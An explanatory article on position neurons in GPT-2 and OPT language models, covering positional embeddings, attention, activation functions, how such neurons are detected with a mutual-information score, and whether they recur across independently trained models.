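# Position neurons in GPT-2 and related positional features in transformer language models

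## How does GPT-2 represent a token and its position?

A position neuron is a unit in a language model whose activation depends mainly on where a token stands in the text and little or not at all on which token it is. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found such neurons in OPT, Meta's family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar search on retrained copies of GPT-2 and found them there too. Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its weights and internal activations. Position is convenient to study this way because each token's true position is known, whatever the text is about.

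GPT-2 is a language model from OpenAI, trained on millions of webpages and described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). Given a text, it outputs the probability that each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2 is a transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. It alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process the vector at each token separately. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of each kind, and GPT-2 medium has 24.

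### From tokens to the residual stream

Take the sentence "The dog chased the cat", treat each word as one token, and follow "chased". GPT-2 looks up two vectors for it. One comes from the token embedding table, which holds a learned vector for each entry in the vocabulary, and it would be the same wherever "chased" stood. The other comes from the positional embedding table, which holds a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions, and it would be the same whatever word stood third. The model adds the two:

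$$x_i^{(0)} = e_i + p_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ is the vector for the position itself. In the smallest GPT-2, each has 768 coordinates. The model adds the two vectors, so the architecture reserves no coordinates for position, and later components that use position have to separate it from the token by direction. The position table has 1,024 vectors, so a text can be at most 1,024 tokens long.

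Training sets every number in the table. In the trained model, neighbouring positions have similar vectors, although nothing in the architecture requires this, and together the vectors trace a helix. Vaswani and colleagues had instead computed their position vectors from a formula, using sines and cosines with wavelengths from $2\pi$ to $10000 \cdot 2\pi$. They also tried a learned table and got nearly identical results, but kept the formula because they thought it might extend to texts longer than those in training.

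From here on, the model keeps one running vector for "chased", called the residual stream at its position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, in which each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token embedding for "chased", the vector for the third position, and the output of every layer so far. Anything added to the stream stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. The position vector can therefore still be there at the last layer, and a component near the output can in principle use it directly.

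Each layer first rescales its copy of the stream by LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + b$$

The mean and variance are taken over the coordinates of a single token's vector, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, $\gamma$ and $b$ are learned, and $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. LayerNorm preserves the size of the positional part only relative to everything else in the stream, so the same $p_i$ has less effect if other layers have added long vectors. As Gurnee and colleagues note, one can fold $\gamma$ and $b$ into the weights of the layer that follows, and researchers analyzing GPT-2 often do this before they compare weights.

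### Attention scores, the causal mask and the first position

Attention is the only route by which anything about "dog" can reach the vector at "chased". An attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, twelve per layer in the smallest GPT-2. Each head multiplies the normalized vector at every position by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, write the query and key as

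$$q_i = x_i W_q + b_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_k + b_K$$

The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of their length $d_h$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

In the smallest GPT-2, $d_h$ is 64. If the coordinates of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_h$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size would leave almost no gradient to train on, so they divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$.

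The causal mask then sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ is greater than $i$, so that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Without the mask the model could look up the very token it is learning to predict. Finally the softmax turns the remaining scores into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Suppose a head at "chased" gives a score of 0 to "The", 2 to "dog" and 1 to "chased" itself. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The later words "the" and "cat" get a weight of exactly zero. The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "chased", which now carries some information about the dog.

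The token at the first position has no earlier tokens to attend to, so in every head it attends to itself with a weight of 1. Its vector at every layer therefore depends only on the token itself and the first row of the positional table. Researchers often put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there, a marker with no content of its own, which makes the vector at that position the same in every text. Many heads nonetheless give this token a large share of their attention, a pattern known as the attention sink.

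The BOS token complicates the search for position neurons, because a neuron that fires there may be responding to the token itself or to its position. Gurnee and colleagues excluded it when they correlated neurons between models. Voita and colleagues excluded it when they looked for neurons that detect particular tokens, since for many neurons it accounted for most of the activations. Ran-Milo and colleagues number positions from 1, while other papers start from 0, so "first position" is clearer than "position 1", which may mean the first token or the second.

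### Why attention needs help with word order

In the score formula, $i$ and $j$ are only labels. The score depends only on the two vectors, so position can affect it only if the vectors contain information about position.

Without position vectors and the mask, GPT-2 could not distinguish "The dog chased the cat" from "The cat chased the dog". The query at "chased" is the same in both sentences and is compared with the same five keys, so the five values get the same weights. Their weighted sum does not depend on the order in which they are added, so the head's output at "chased" is also the same. This holds for every other word too, including "dog" and "cat", which swap places. The next layer therefore starts from the same five vectors in both sentences, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

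Restoring the mask breaks this symmetry, because "chased" can now attend to "dog" in one sentence and to "cat" in the other. But a full stop at the end of each sentence would still get the same output from the first layer, because it attends to the same five words in both. The difference can reach the full stop only from the second layer on, when the vectors at the earlier words reflect what came before each of them. A model with no position encoding (NoPE) can recover some order this way.

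Transformer designers can add position information to the residual stream, as in GPT-2 and OPT, or put it into the attention scores, as rotary encoding does by rotating queries and keys. They can also supply no explicit position information and rely on the causal mask.

The choice affects which kind of position information the model has. GPT-2's table supplies absolute position, which is a token's place counted from the start of the text. Relative position is the distance between two tokens. Adding "Yesterday afternoon" to the start of the example moves "dog" from the second position to the fourth, but its distance from "chased" is still one. A head that attends to the previous token needs this distance, and in GPT-2 it must get it from two absolute position vectors, one in the query and one in the key. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids because, for any fixed offset $k$, the vector for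 position $i+k$ is a linear function of the vector for position $i$, which they expected to make attention by offset easy to learn. A learned table doesn't guarantee this relation, so any regularity in it must come from training.

### The MLP neuron, and what "on" means

After attention, the stream at "chased" goes through another LayerNorm and into the MLP layer, which in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons. Neuron $n$ computes

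$$a_n = \sigma(w_{\mathrm{in}}^{n} \cdot x + b_{\mathrm{in}}^{n})$$

and adds $a_n w_{\mathrm{out}}^{n}$ to the residual stream. The input weights $w_{\mathrm{in}}^{n}$ pick out one direction of the normalized stream, the bias $b_{\mathrm{in}}^{n}$ shifts the threshold, the activation function $\sigma$ bends the result, and the output weights $w_{\mathrm{out}}^{n}$ fix the direction in which the neuron writes. The layer's output is the sum over all its neurons plus one output bias.

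Every position gets the same weights. A neuron has no separate input for position, and its activation can vary with position only if the vector $x$ does. For the first MLP layer it is easy to see how that could happen. Leave attention and LayerNorm aside, and the quantity inside $\sigma$ is

$$w_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot e_i + w_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot p_i + b_{\mathrm{in}}$$

The first term depends on the token and the second on the position. If the position term varies widely and the token term hardly varies, the neuron is a position neuron. In a made-up example, the token term stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and the position term plus the bias is 2 from the 100th to the 200th position and −3 everywhere else. For any text, the total is at least 1.5 inside that range and at most −2.5 outside it.

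The activation function determines whether we can call this neuron "on" inside the range and "off" outside it. OPT uses the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, so outside the range the neuron outputs exactly zero and adds nothing to the stream. Voita and colleagues could therefore base their whole analysis on whether a neuron was active, without choosing a threshold.

GPT-2 uses the GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define as

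$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The ReLU multiplies its input by zero or one according to the sign. The GELU multiplies it by a number that rises smoothly from zero to one. For the invented neuron this makes little difference, because an input of −2.5 gives about −0.016, which is close enough to off. Nearer to zero it matters more. At an input of about −0.75 the GELU reaches its lowest value, roughly −0.17, and there the neuron writes a small amount of the opposite of its usual output.

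*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) describes the GELU and the ReLU as members of one family, $zF(z)$, where $F(z)$ is the probability that the input $z$ exceeds a random threshold. The threshold is normally distributed for the GELU and always zero for the ReLU. On this account, a GELU neuron has a closed region, an open region and a transition between them. Gurnee and colleagues count a GPT-2 neuron as active when its activation is above zero. This is reasonable because the GELU is positive exactly when its input is, but it counts activations of −0.17 and −0.001 as equally inactive. An on-off pattern therefore poorly describes a neuron whose input is often in the transition region.

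### Position neurons, positional directions and decodable position

Papers apply the word "positional" to neurons, to directions and to information, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A position neuron is a single hidden unit of an MLP layer. A positional direction is a unit vector $u$ in the residual stream's space whose dot product with the stream at each position, averaged over many texts, changes with position. GPT-2 has such directions before any neuron has fired, because the positional table adds them to the stream. A position neuron reads position from the stream along its input weights and writes it back along its output weights. But a model can have positional directions without position neurons, and finding a direction does not identify the component that wrote it.

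Decodable position is a weaker notion. Researchers test for it with a probe, a small model, usually linear, that they train to predict some property from a network's internal vectors. If a probe recovers a token's position, the vectors contain that information, but later layers may not use it. We would learn almost nothing from a successful probe at GPT-2's input, because the model has just added a position vector to every token.

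Testing whether a model uses a signal requires changing the signal and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too. Ran-Milo and colleagues did this for the attention sink in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using 300 texts of 40 tokens each. In the unaltered model, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.563 over layers 4 to 11. When they swapped the raw position vectors of the first two positions in the output of the first MLP layer, the weight fell only slightly, to 0.557. When they swapped a processed version, consisting of the position vector plus the first MLP layer's response to it, the weight fell to 0.035. The sink's location therefore depends on the first MLP layer's response to the position vector and is not determined by the raw vector, which is also present in the stream. The experiment covers only the attention sink,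 and other heads in GPT-2 may well use the raw vectors.

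## How are position neurons found, and what kinds are there?

Voita and colleagues came across position neurons while counting neurons that never fire. They ran the OPT models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, legal documents, code, mathematics and other text, and found that many neurons in the first half of the networks never fired, or were "dead". In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. A few others fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. Voita and colleagues then searched every model for neurons whose activity depends on position.

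The search for position neurons covered MLP neurons, not the coordinates of the residual stream. In principle, one could rotate the residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the model's output, so no single coordinate has to mean anything. Rotating the neurons in an MLP layer would generally change the output, because the layer applies its activation function to each neuron separately. This makes training somewhat more likely to align a feature, such as a range of positions, with a single neuron.

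### Measuring how much a neuron depends on position

For this search, Voita and colleagues used texts from Wikipedia, DM Mathematics (mathematics problems) and Codeparrot (program code). Each text filled OPT's whole 2,048-token window, so every position occurred equally often. At each token, they recorded whether each neuron was on, meaning its activation was above zero. They ran all of this on one GPU by loading a large model one layer at a time.

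Let $f_i$ be the share of texts in which a neuron is on at position $i$, and let $f$ be the average of $f_i$ over all $T = 2048$ positions. The mutual information between position and the neuron's on-off state is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[f_i \log\frac{f_i}{f} + (1-f_i)\log\frac{1-f_i}{1-f}\right]$$

If the neuron is on equally often everywhere, each $f_i$ equals $f$, all the logarithms are zero, and so is $I$. The same quantity is easier to interpret in another form:

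$$I = H(f) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(f_i), \qquad H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

Here $H(f)$ is the entropy of the neuron's state, which measures how uncertain we are about whether it is on at a randomly chosen token. The sum is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the token's position. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if $I$ was above 0.05.

Their appendix derives the formula but writes "log" without giving a base. Suppose it is the natural logarithm, and take a neuron that is on at exactly half of all positions, the same ones in every text. Every $f_i$ is 0 or 1, so no uncertainty remains once we know the position, and the neuron scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the highest score possible. A neuron that is on at exactly the first 18 positions has $f = 18/2048 \approx 0.0088$, and its score is

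$$-0.0088 \ln 0.0088 - 0.9912 \ln 0.9912 \approx 0.0504$$

This just passes. A neuron that is on only at the first 17 positions scores 0.048 and fails, and one that is on only at the first position scores about 0.004. With logarithms to base 2, a neuron would need to be on at the first 12 positions to pass.

The cut therefore excludes neurons that perfectly detect very early positions, possibly including some of the neurons that prompted the search. It also excludes a neuron that is active everywhere except at the first 17 positions, because $H(q) = H(1-q)$.

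The cutoff also admits neurons that depend only weakly on position. For example, a neuron that is on for two thirds of the tokens in the first half of each text and one third of those in the second half would score 0.057 and pass, although knowing the position removes only about 8% of the uncertainty about its state. For the detector of the first 17 positions, knowing the position removes all of the uncertainty. Dividing $I$ by $H(f)$ would rank the detector higher instead, which fits the definition of a position neuron better.

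The test also ignores how strongly a neuron fires, because it uses only whether the neuron is on or off. For example, a neuron whose activation rose steadily from 1 at the start of every text to 3 at the end would indicate position very well, but it would score zero because it would always be on.

Sampling noise is a minor concern at this threshold, because with a million tokens it would give a neuron whose activation didn't depend on position a score of only about 0.001. A more serious problem is that the text itself may vary with position. Program files often open with licence notices and import statements, so if the texts start where the files start, a neuron that responds to import statements will fire more often at early positions. Using three very different kinds of text helps, since mathematics problems have no import statements. The best evidence comes from neurons that are always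 on in some ranges of positions and always off in others, because it is hard to see how the words could produce the same pattern in all three kinds of text.

### Four activation patterns

The score treats positions as unordered labels, so shuffling the 2,048 positions would not change it. It can be used to detect that a neuron depends on position, but not how. Voita and colleagues therefore plotted each selected neuron's activation frequency against position and sorted the curves into four types. The examples in the table are invented, and their scores use natural logarithms.

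| Pattern | Invented example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | On in every other block of 256 positions | 0.69 |
| Both extremes | On for the first 512 positions, off afterwards | 0.56 |
| One extreme | Off for the first 1,024 positions, then on for half of all tokens | 0.22 |
| Other | On for two thirds of tokens in the first half, one third in the second | 0.06 |

An oscillatory neuron switches on and off repeatedly along the text. A both-extremes neuron is always on in one range of positions and always off in another, without oscillating. Most often it has a single threshold and fires only before or only after a certain position. A one-extreme neuron has only one of these two kinds of range. In one example, position alone determines whether the neuron fires in the first half of the text, but in the second half this depends on the text. The remaining neurons fire with a frequency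 that varies with position but never settles at 0 or 1, and they typically have the lowest scores.

Each type has a strong and a weak form. For the first three types, a strong neuron's frequency is exactly 0 or 1 in the relevant ranges, and a weak neuron's is only close to 0 or 1. If the both-extremes neuron in the table were instead on for 95% of tokens in the first 512 positions and for 5% afterwards, its score would fall from 0.56 to 0.39, still far above the cutoff. For the neurons that never reach an extreme, the strong form has a smoother curve than the weak form. The frequency at one position predicts the frequency at neighbouring positions well, so the curve looks thin when plotted.

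Only the strong oscillatory and strong both-extremes neurons behave as perfect or near-perfect indicators of position. Many of the others respond to both position and text, so counting all four types together can give the wrong impression of how much of a layer works independently of the text.

### Teams of neurons and stages of depth

The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strong oscillatory neurons. Voita and colleagues plotted the ranges of positions in which each one is on and found that all ten have nearly the same pattern, shifted along the text by different amounts. Together the neurons cover all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant.

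A shifted pattern of this kind could arise if part of the position signal goes round a circle as position increases, as it does on the helix in GPT-2's position table. The dot product of a neuron's input weights with this signal would then rise and fall like a cosine, and the bias and ReLU would turn that wave into alternating stretches of on and off. A second neuron whose input weights point in a different direction in the same plane would get the same wave, shifted along the sequence. Ten such neurons would look coordinated even if each had learned its direction separately, though their even coverage suggests that training did something to spread them out.

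Ten on-off neurons have at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so on their own they could not distinguish 2,048 positions. Repeating patterns distinguish even fewer, because the same combination returns after each cycle. Both-extremes neurons can resolve some of this ambiguity by indicating which broad part of the text the token is in. The two types would work like the minute and hour hands of a clock. Voita and colleagues conclude that the smaller models can work out a token's absolute position rather accurately from the two types together. They base this on the activation patterns, and did not test whether switching off any of the ten neurons made the model's predictions worse.

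Position neurons become more common and then rarer twice over the depth of the network, first within roughly the first third of the layers and then over the remaining layers. In the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, both-extremes neurons are the more common type in the first of these stages, and oscillatory neurons are the more common type in the second. In the 13B and 30B models, both-extremes neurons are less prominent in the second stage.

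The first stage coincides with the layers where Voita and colleagues found the dead neurons and many neurons that detect particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. They hypothesize from the neurons' locations that the model first uses position locally, to help recognize such sequences, and later uses it over longer stretches of text to help represent meaning. The patterns in the second stage are also weaker, which fits Voita's earlier argument that a network trained to predict the next token gradually loses information about the current one, including its position.

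### The effects of size, training length and LayerNorm

Position neurons appear at every model size studied, but the larger models lack the types that indicate position most precisely. Oscillatory neurons are the most common type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters and are absent from the larger ones. From 13B to 66B, both-extremes neurons are also absent, and one-extreme neurons become more common.

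Training length has a similar effect. Voita and colleagues trained their own 125M model with the OPT setup on OpenWebText, a 3-billion-token open copy of GPT-2's training data, and examined it after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. The model had very strong position neurons at all three points, but oscillatory neurons only at the last. A neuron that separates early tokens from late ones therefore seems easier to learn than one that switches on and off many times. A version of the model without position encoding also developed position neurons, but no oscillatory ones.

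Unlike the other models in the family, the 350M model has no dead neurons, and its neurons are much less selective about which tokens trigger them. Voita and colleagues attribute this to LayerNorm, which this model applies after each attention and MLP block, while the others apply it before. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) independently reports the same peculiarity in the 350M checkpoint. With only one such model, we cannot be sure that LayerNorm is responsible. But the 350M model does have position neurons, so they do not depend on the other models' sparse early layers or on applying LayerNorm before each block. This is evidence that position neurons are not a by-product of the sparsity that leaves so many neurons dead, which one might otherwise suspect because every model in the family uses ReLU.

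### Do larger models use absolute position less?

Voita and colleagues infer from the changes with size that stronger models "tend to abstract away from absolute position". They connect this with a finding by Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) that absolute position encodings hurt performance on reasoning problems longer than those in training. On this view, a better model relies less on a token's absolute position, such as being the 1,307th, and uses more meaningful information instead.

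A more mundane possibility is that the larger models took too few training steps to develop oscillatory neurons. Meta trained all the OPT models on 300 billion tokens but used larger batches for most of the larger models, so those models received fewer weight updates. The table combines the settings published with the models in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) and the step counts in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022). The step counts for 2.7B and 66B are 300 billion tokens divided by the batch size. The table omits the 350M model because its architecture is different.

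| Model | Tokens per batch | Peak learning rate | Training steps | Oscillatory neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.5 million | 0.00060 | 600,000 | Yes |
| 1.3B | 1 million | 0.00020 | 300,000 | Yes |
| 2.7B | 1 million | 0.00016 | about 300,000 | Yes |
| 6.7B | 2 million | 0.00012 | 150,000 | No |
| 13B | 4 million | 0.00010 | 75,000 | No |
| 30B | 4 million | 0.00010 | 75,000 | No |
| 66B | 2 million | 0.00008 | about 150,000 | No |

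Every model with oscillatory neurons was trained for at least 300,000 steps, and every model without them for at most 150,000. The 125M model that Voita and colleagues trained themselves had no oscillatory neurons at 150,000 steps but had them at 300,000. The number of steps, rather than model size, could therefore fully explain the split between small and large models. The larger models also made smaller updates at each step, because the optimizer, AdamW, scales each update by the learning rate, and the 6.7B model's peak learning rate was a fifth of the 125M model's.

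This explanation fails if the number of training tokens matters rather than the number of steps, because the large models were trained on as many tokens as the small ones. At OPT's usual batch size, the 125M model would have been trained on 75 billion tokens after 150,000 batches, a quarter of the 6.7B model's total. Larger models also tend to need fewer steps to reach a given loss, so they might need fewer to develop oscillatory neurons.

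Comparing models at the same training step would take fairly little compute and could separate the effect of model size from that of the number of steps. *Training Trajectories* lists checkpoints saved at 140,000 steps for the 125M, 1.3B and 6.7B models. If the two smaller models have no oscillatory neurons at that point, the number of steps probably explains most of the difference. If they already have them, size is the more likely explanation, although the learning rates would still differ.

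The test could also miss positional information in larger models. They might represent position by how strongly neurons fire, which the test does not measure. Voita and colleagues also found that, excluding dead neurons, neurons in larger models fire less often. Since $I$ can never exceed $H(f)$, a neuron that fires on less than about 0.87% of tokens cannot reach 0.05, however closely it follows position. A fixed cutoff could therefore find fewer position neurons in a large model. Less frequent firing is a poor explanation for the missing oscillatory neurons, though, unless they had become so selective that each one covered fewer than 18 positions.

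Another possibility is that larger models spread position over many neurons, each of which also responds to other things. This is called superposition, and it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that fire on the same tokens in different models, using OPT, Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction of neurons that are shared would fall to about 40% of its earlier value. The shared neurons became more selective in larger models, while the rest still responded to a mix of features.

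Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. The features that reduce the model's loss most get neurons mostly to themselves, and the less useful ones share. They did not study position, and it isn't obvious what their account predicts for it. Absolute position is available at every token, so if it were very useful, it should keep its own neurons as the model grows. If oscillatory neurons lose this competition, that would support the view that fine-grained absolute position matters less to a large model, which is close to what Voita and colleagues inferred.

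OPT also doesn't seem short of neurons in the layers concerned. The early layers of the 66B model have thousands of dead neurons, along with many that respond to a single word. The model has 5,351 token detectors in all, more than any smaller OPT model, so whatever removed the oscillatory neurons did not remove single-neuron features in general. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found that many early-layer neurons each respond to a large set of unrelated short sequences. It also found that as models got larger, some features gained dedicated neurons, others split into finer features, and many stayed the same or changed at random. Whether a model has one kind of position neuron is therefore weak evidence about how it handles position overall.

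A more direct approach is to change the absolute positions themselves. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, published before Voita and colleagues' study, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) gave a model an ordinary sentence but took its position vectors from further along the table. With a shift of 100, a marker at the start keeps the first position, and the words after it get the vectors for the 102nd position onward. The distances between the words stay the same, so a model that used only those distances would perform equally well after the shift.

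Sinha and colleagues tested OPT models from 125M to 30B parameters on six tasks, including answering questions about everyday physical situations, answering science exam questions and recognizing paraphrases. The prompts contained either no worked examples or five. On most tasks, performance fell when the text started anywhere but the usual position, especially without examples. If anything, the shift affected larger models more. Sinha and colleagues suggested that position embeddings may need more data or training as models grow, which fits the explanation by training steps fairly well.

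Part of this result may be an artefact. A small model that answers close to chance has little accuracy to lose, so a larger drop in a larger model does not necessarily mean that it depends more on position. The shifted inputs are also unlike anything in training, since a gap of 100 unused positions follows the marker. The effect was also erratic, and for many prompts accuracy was highest at one of the shifted starts. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the larger OPT models ignore absolute position. A model can lack oscillatory neurons and still use the position vectors directly, through its attention heads or combinations of neurons that the test does not pick out. The safest conclusion from the OPT data is that larger models have fewer neurons that indicate position sharply, possibly as much because of how Meta trained them as because of their size.

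### Position neurons and the key-value view of MLP layers

Voita and colleagues' second conclusion, about what MLP layers do, is better supported. In 2021 and 2022, Geva and colleagues proposed that these layers work as key-value memories. A neuron's input weights are the key, which matches some pattern in the text, such as a phrase or a topic. Its output weights are the value, which the neuron adds to the residual stream when the key matches. To read a value, researchers multiply it by the model's output vocabulary matrix, which gives a score for each token. The neuron makes tokens with positive scores more likely to come next and tokens with negative scores less likely.

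The token detectors in OPT fit this description fairly well. A neuron counts as a token detector if it fires at least 95% of the time when one of a handful of tokens appears, and if those tokens account for at least 95% of its activations. One such neuron in the 66B model fires on "weather" in its various spellings. Its output raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors write a vector that points away from the tokens that trigger them, so even here the value both proposes a next token and removes information about the current one.

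Strong position neurons don't fit the view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories. They fire at the same positions in an encyclopedia article, a mathematics problem and a program, so their keys don't match patterns in the text. According to Voita and colleagues, their values do not seem to encode a meaningful distribution over the vocabulary either.

The argument about keys is better supported than the one about values. It follows directly from the activation frequencies, and one strong position neuron would refute the claim that every key matches text. For the values, Voita and colleagues report an impression, not a measurement. A value vector with no obvious meaning as a list of tokens may still be useful to a later attention head that uses position. We would expect a position neuron's output to look like this if it were mainly for later layers to use.

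Position neurons are exceptions to the key-value view's claim about text and next tokens, which was the interesting part of the proposal. A defender of that view could reply that a key may match anything in the residual stream, including position. The description would then hold for every MLP neuron, but it would mean only that a neuron reads one direction and writes another.

Ten of the 3,072 neurons in the second layer of the 125M model are strong oscillatory neurons, and even with the other types added, position neurons may be a small minority. The key-value view could therefore still describe most of the layer well. It becomes misleading when someone applies it to a neuron without first checking what makes the neuron fire. Any output vector gives some tokens the highest scores, so a list of "promoted" tokens for a position neuron is easy to produce and may mean nothing.

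## Do independently trained models learn the same position neurons?

The OPT models differ in size, batch size and learning rate, so comparing them cannot show whether two models trained in the same way would learn the same position neurons. Every GPT-2 might learn a neuron that switches off at the 100th position, or that neuron might depend on the random seed, which determines the initial weights. Gurnee and colleagues examined this using GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds.

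Two models share a representation if their internal vectors contain the same information, and they share an implementation if individual components do the same job in each. All copies of GPT-2 share a representation of absolute position, because each has a positional embedding table. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much copies that differ only in their seed also share an implementation. They expected these copies to agree more than models that differ in size, data or design, so their results give a rough upper limit on agreement between such models.

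### Matching neurons across random seeds

A Stanford group had trained five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium on OpenWebText. Gurnee and colleagues ran them on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, cut into contexts of 512 tokens. For neuron $i$ in copy $a$ and neuron $j$ in another copy $m$, they computed the Pearson correlation

$$\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i-\mu_i)(v^j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}$$

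where $v^i$ is the neuron's activation at each token, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall together in exact proportion. A neuron's partner in copy $m$ is whichever neuron, in any layer, correlates with it best. Nothing prevents two neurons in copy $a$ from having the same partner.

The best of 98,304 candidates may correlate fairly well with a neuron even if none of them does the same job. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in copy $m$ by a random Gaussian matrix, which replaces the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, and again took the best correlation, $\bar\rho$. If individual neurons had no special status, they would match no better than the mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference, averaged over the other four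 copies:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}} \left(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_{j}\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{a,m}\right)$$

If a neuron's best partners have an average correlation of 0.80 and the best mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and conceded that this threshold was arbitrary.

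Few neurons are universal by this standard. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) met it, although the paper gives 1.23%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small, or about 1,530 of 36,864 neurons, and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family that uses rotary encoding. A neuron with a good partner in one copy usually had one in all of them. For the universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the best and worst of the four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. Partners also tended to lie at similar depths.

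The high figure for GPT-2 small is unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, so size cannot be the whole explanation. The power law that Dravid and colleagues found for shared neurons doesn't explain the figure either. With an exponent of 0.6 and 1,530 universal neurons in GPT-2 small, the law predicts about 2,800 in GPT-2 medium, which has fewer than half that many. But the two groups used different criteria, and one pair of model sizes is a weak test of a scaling law.

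### What universal neurons have in common

Universal neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia typically have large weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. Universal neurons also tend to have a strongly negative input bias and to be off for most tokens. Their inputs before the activation function have high skew and kurtosis, so they are usually negative but occasionally very positive. For other neurons, the skew is about 0 and the kurtosis about 3, as for a normal distribution. This profile of universal neurons fits a neuron that activates for one specific feature, such as a word.

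It doesn't fit an oscillatory neuron. If a neuron's input is a sine wave in position, its skew is 0 and its kurtosis is 1.5, half that of a normal distribution, and with no bias the neuron is on for half of all tokens. These numbers are derived from the shape of a sine wave, not measured. They suggest that selecting interpretable neurons by high kurtosis would miss some of the clearest position neurons.

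To sort the universal neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token yes or no on a property, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains. The largest family consists of unigram neurons, which fire on a particular word or part of a word and are mostly in the first two layers. Some of these respond to a single letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it; 18 of the 26 letters have at least one such neuron. Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Other neurons respond to grammatical features, such as negation or plurals, or to topics and kinds of text, such as places in Canada or medical abstracts. In the later layers, nearly all universal neurons raise or lower the probability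 of a recognizable set of next tokens.

### The position family in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues used the mutual-information test from the OPT study to find position neurons, and they report similar results. The neurons have varied patterns and are concentrated in the first three layers (layers 0 to 2). These layers are the first quarter of GPT-2 small and the first eighth of GPT-2 medium.

The paper plots a few of these neurons in its opening figure and 20 more, all from GPT-2 small, in its appendix. Each plot shows the neuron's average activation at every position, with a shaded band of one standard deviation around it. Unlike the mutual-information score, the plots show how strongly the neuron fires. The narrower the band is compared with the rise and fall of the curve, the more the neuron's activation depends on position rather than on the text.

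Gurnee and colleagues don't give the total number of position neurons, but there are at least twenty, or about 1.3% of the universal neurons in GPT-2 small. More importantly, they started their search for families from neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5, and their plots show only universal position neurons. We therefore know that some position neurons recur across seeds, but not whether these are most of the position neurons in a given model or a small part of them.

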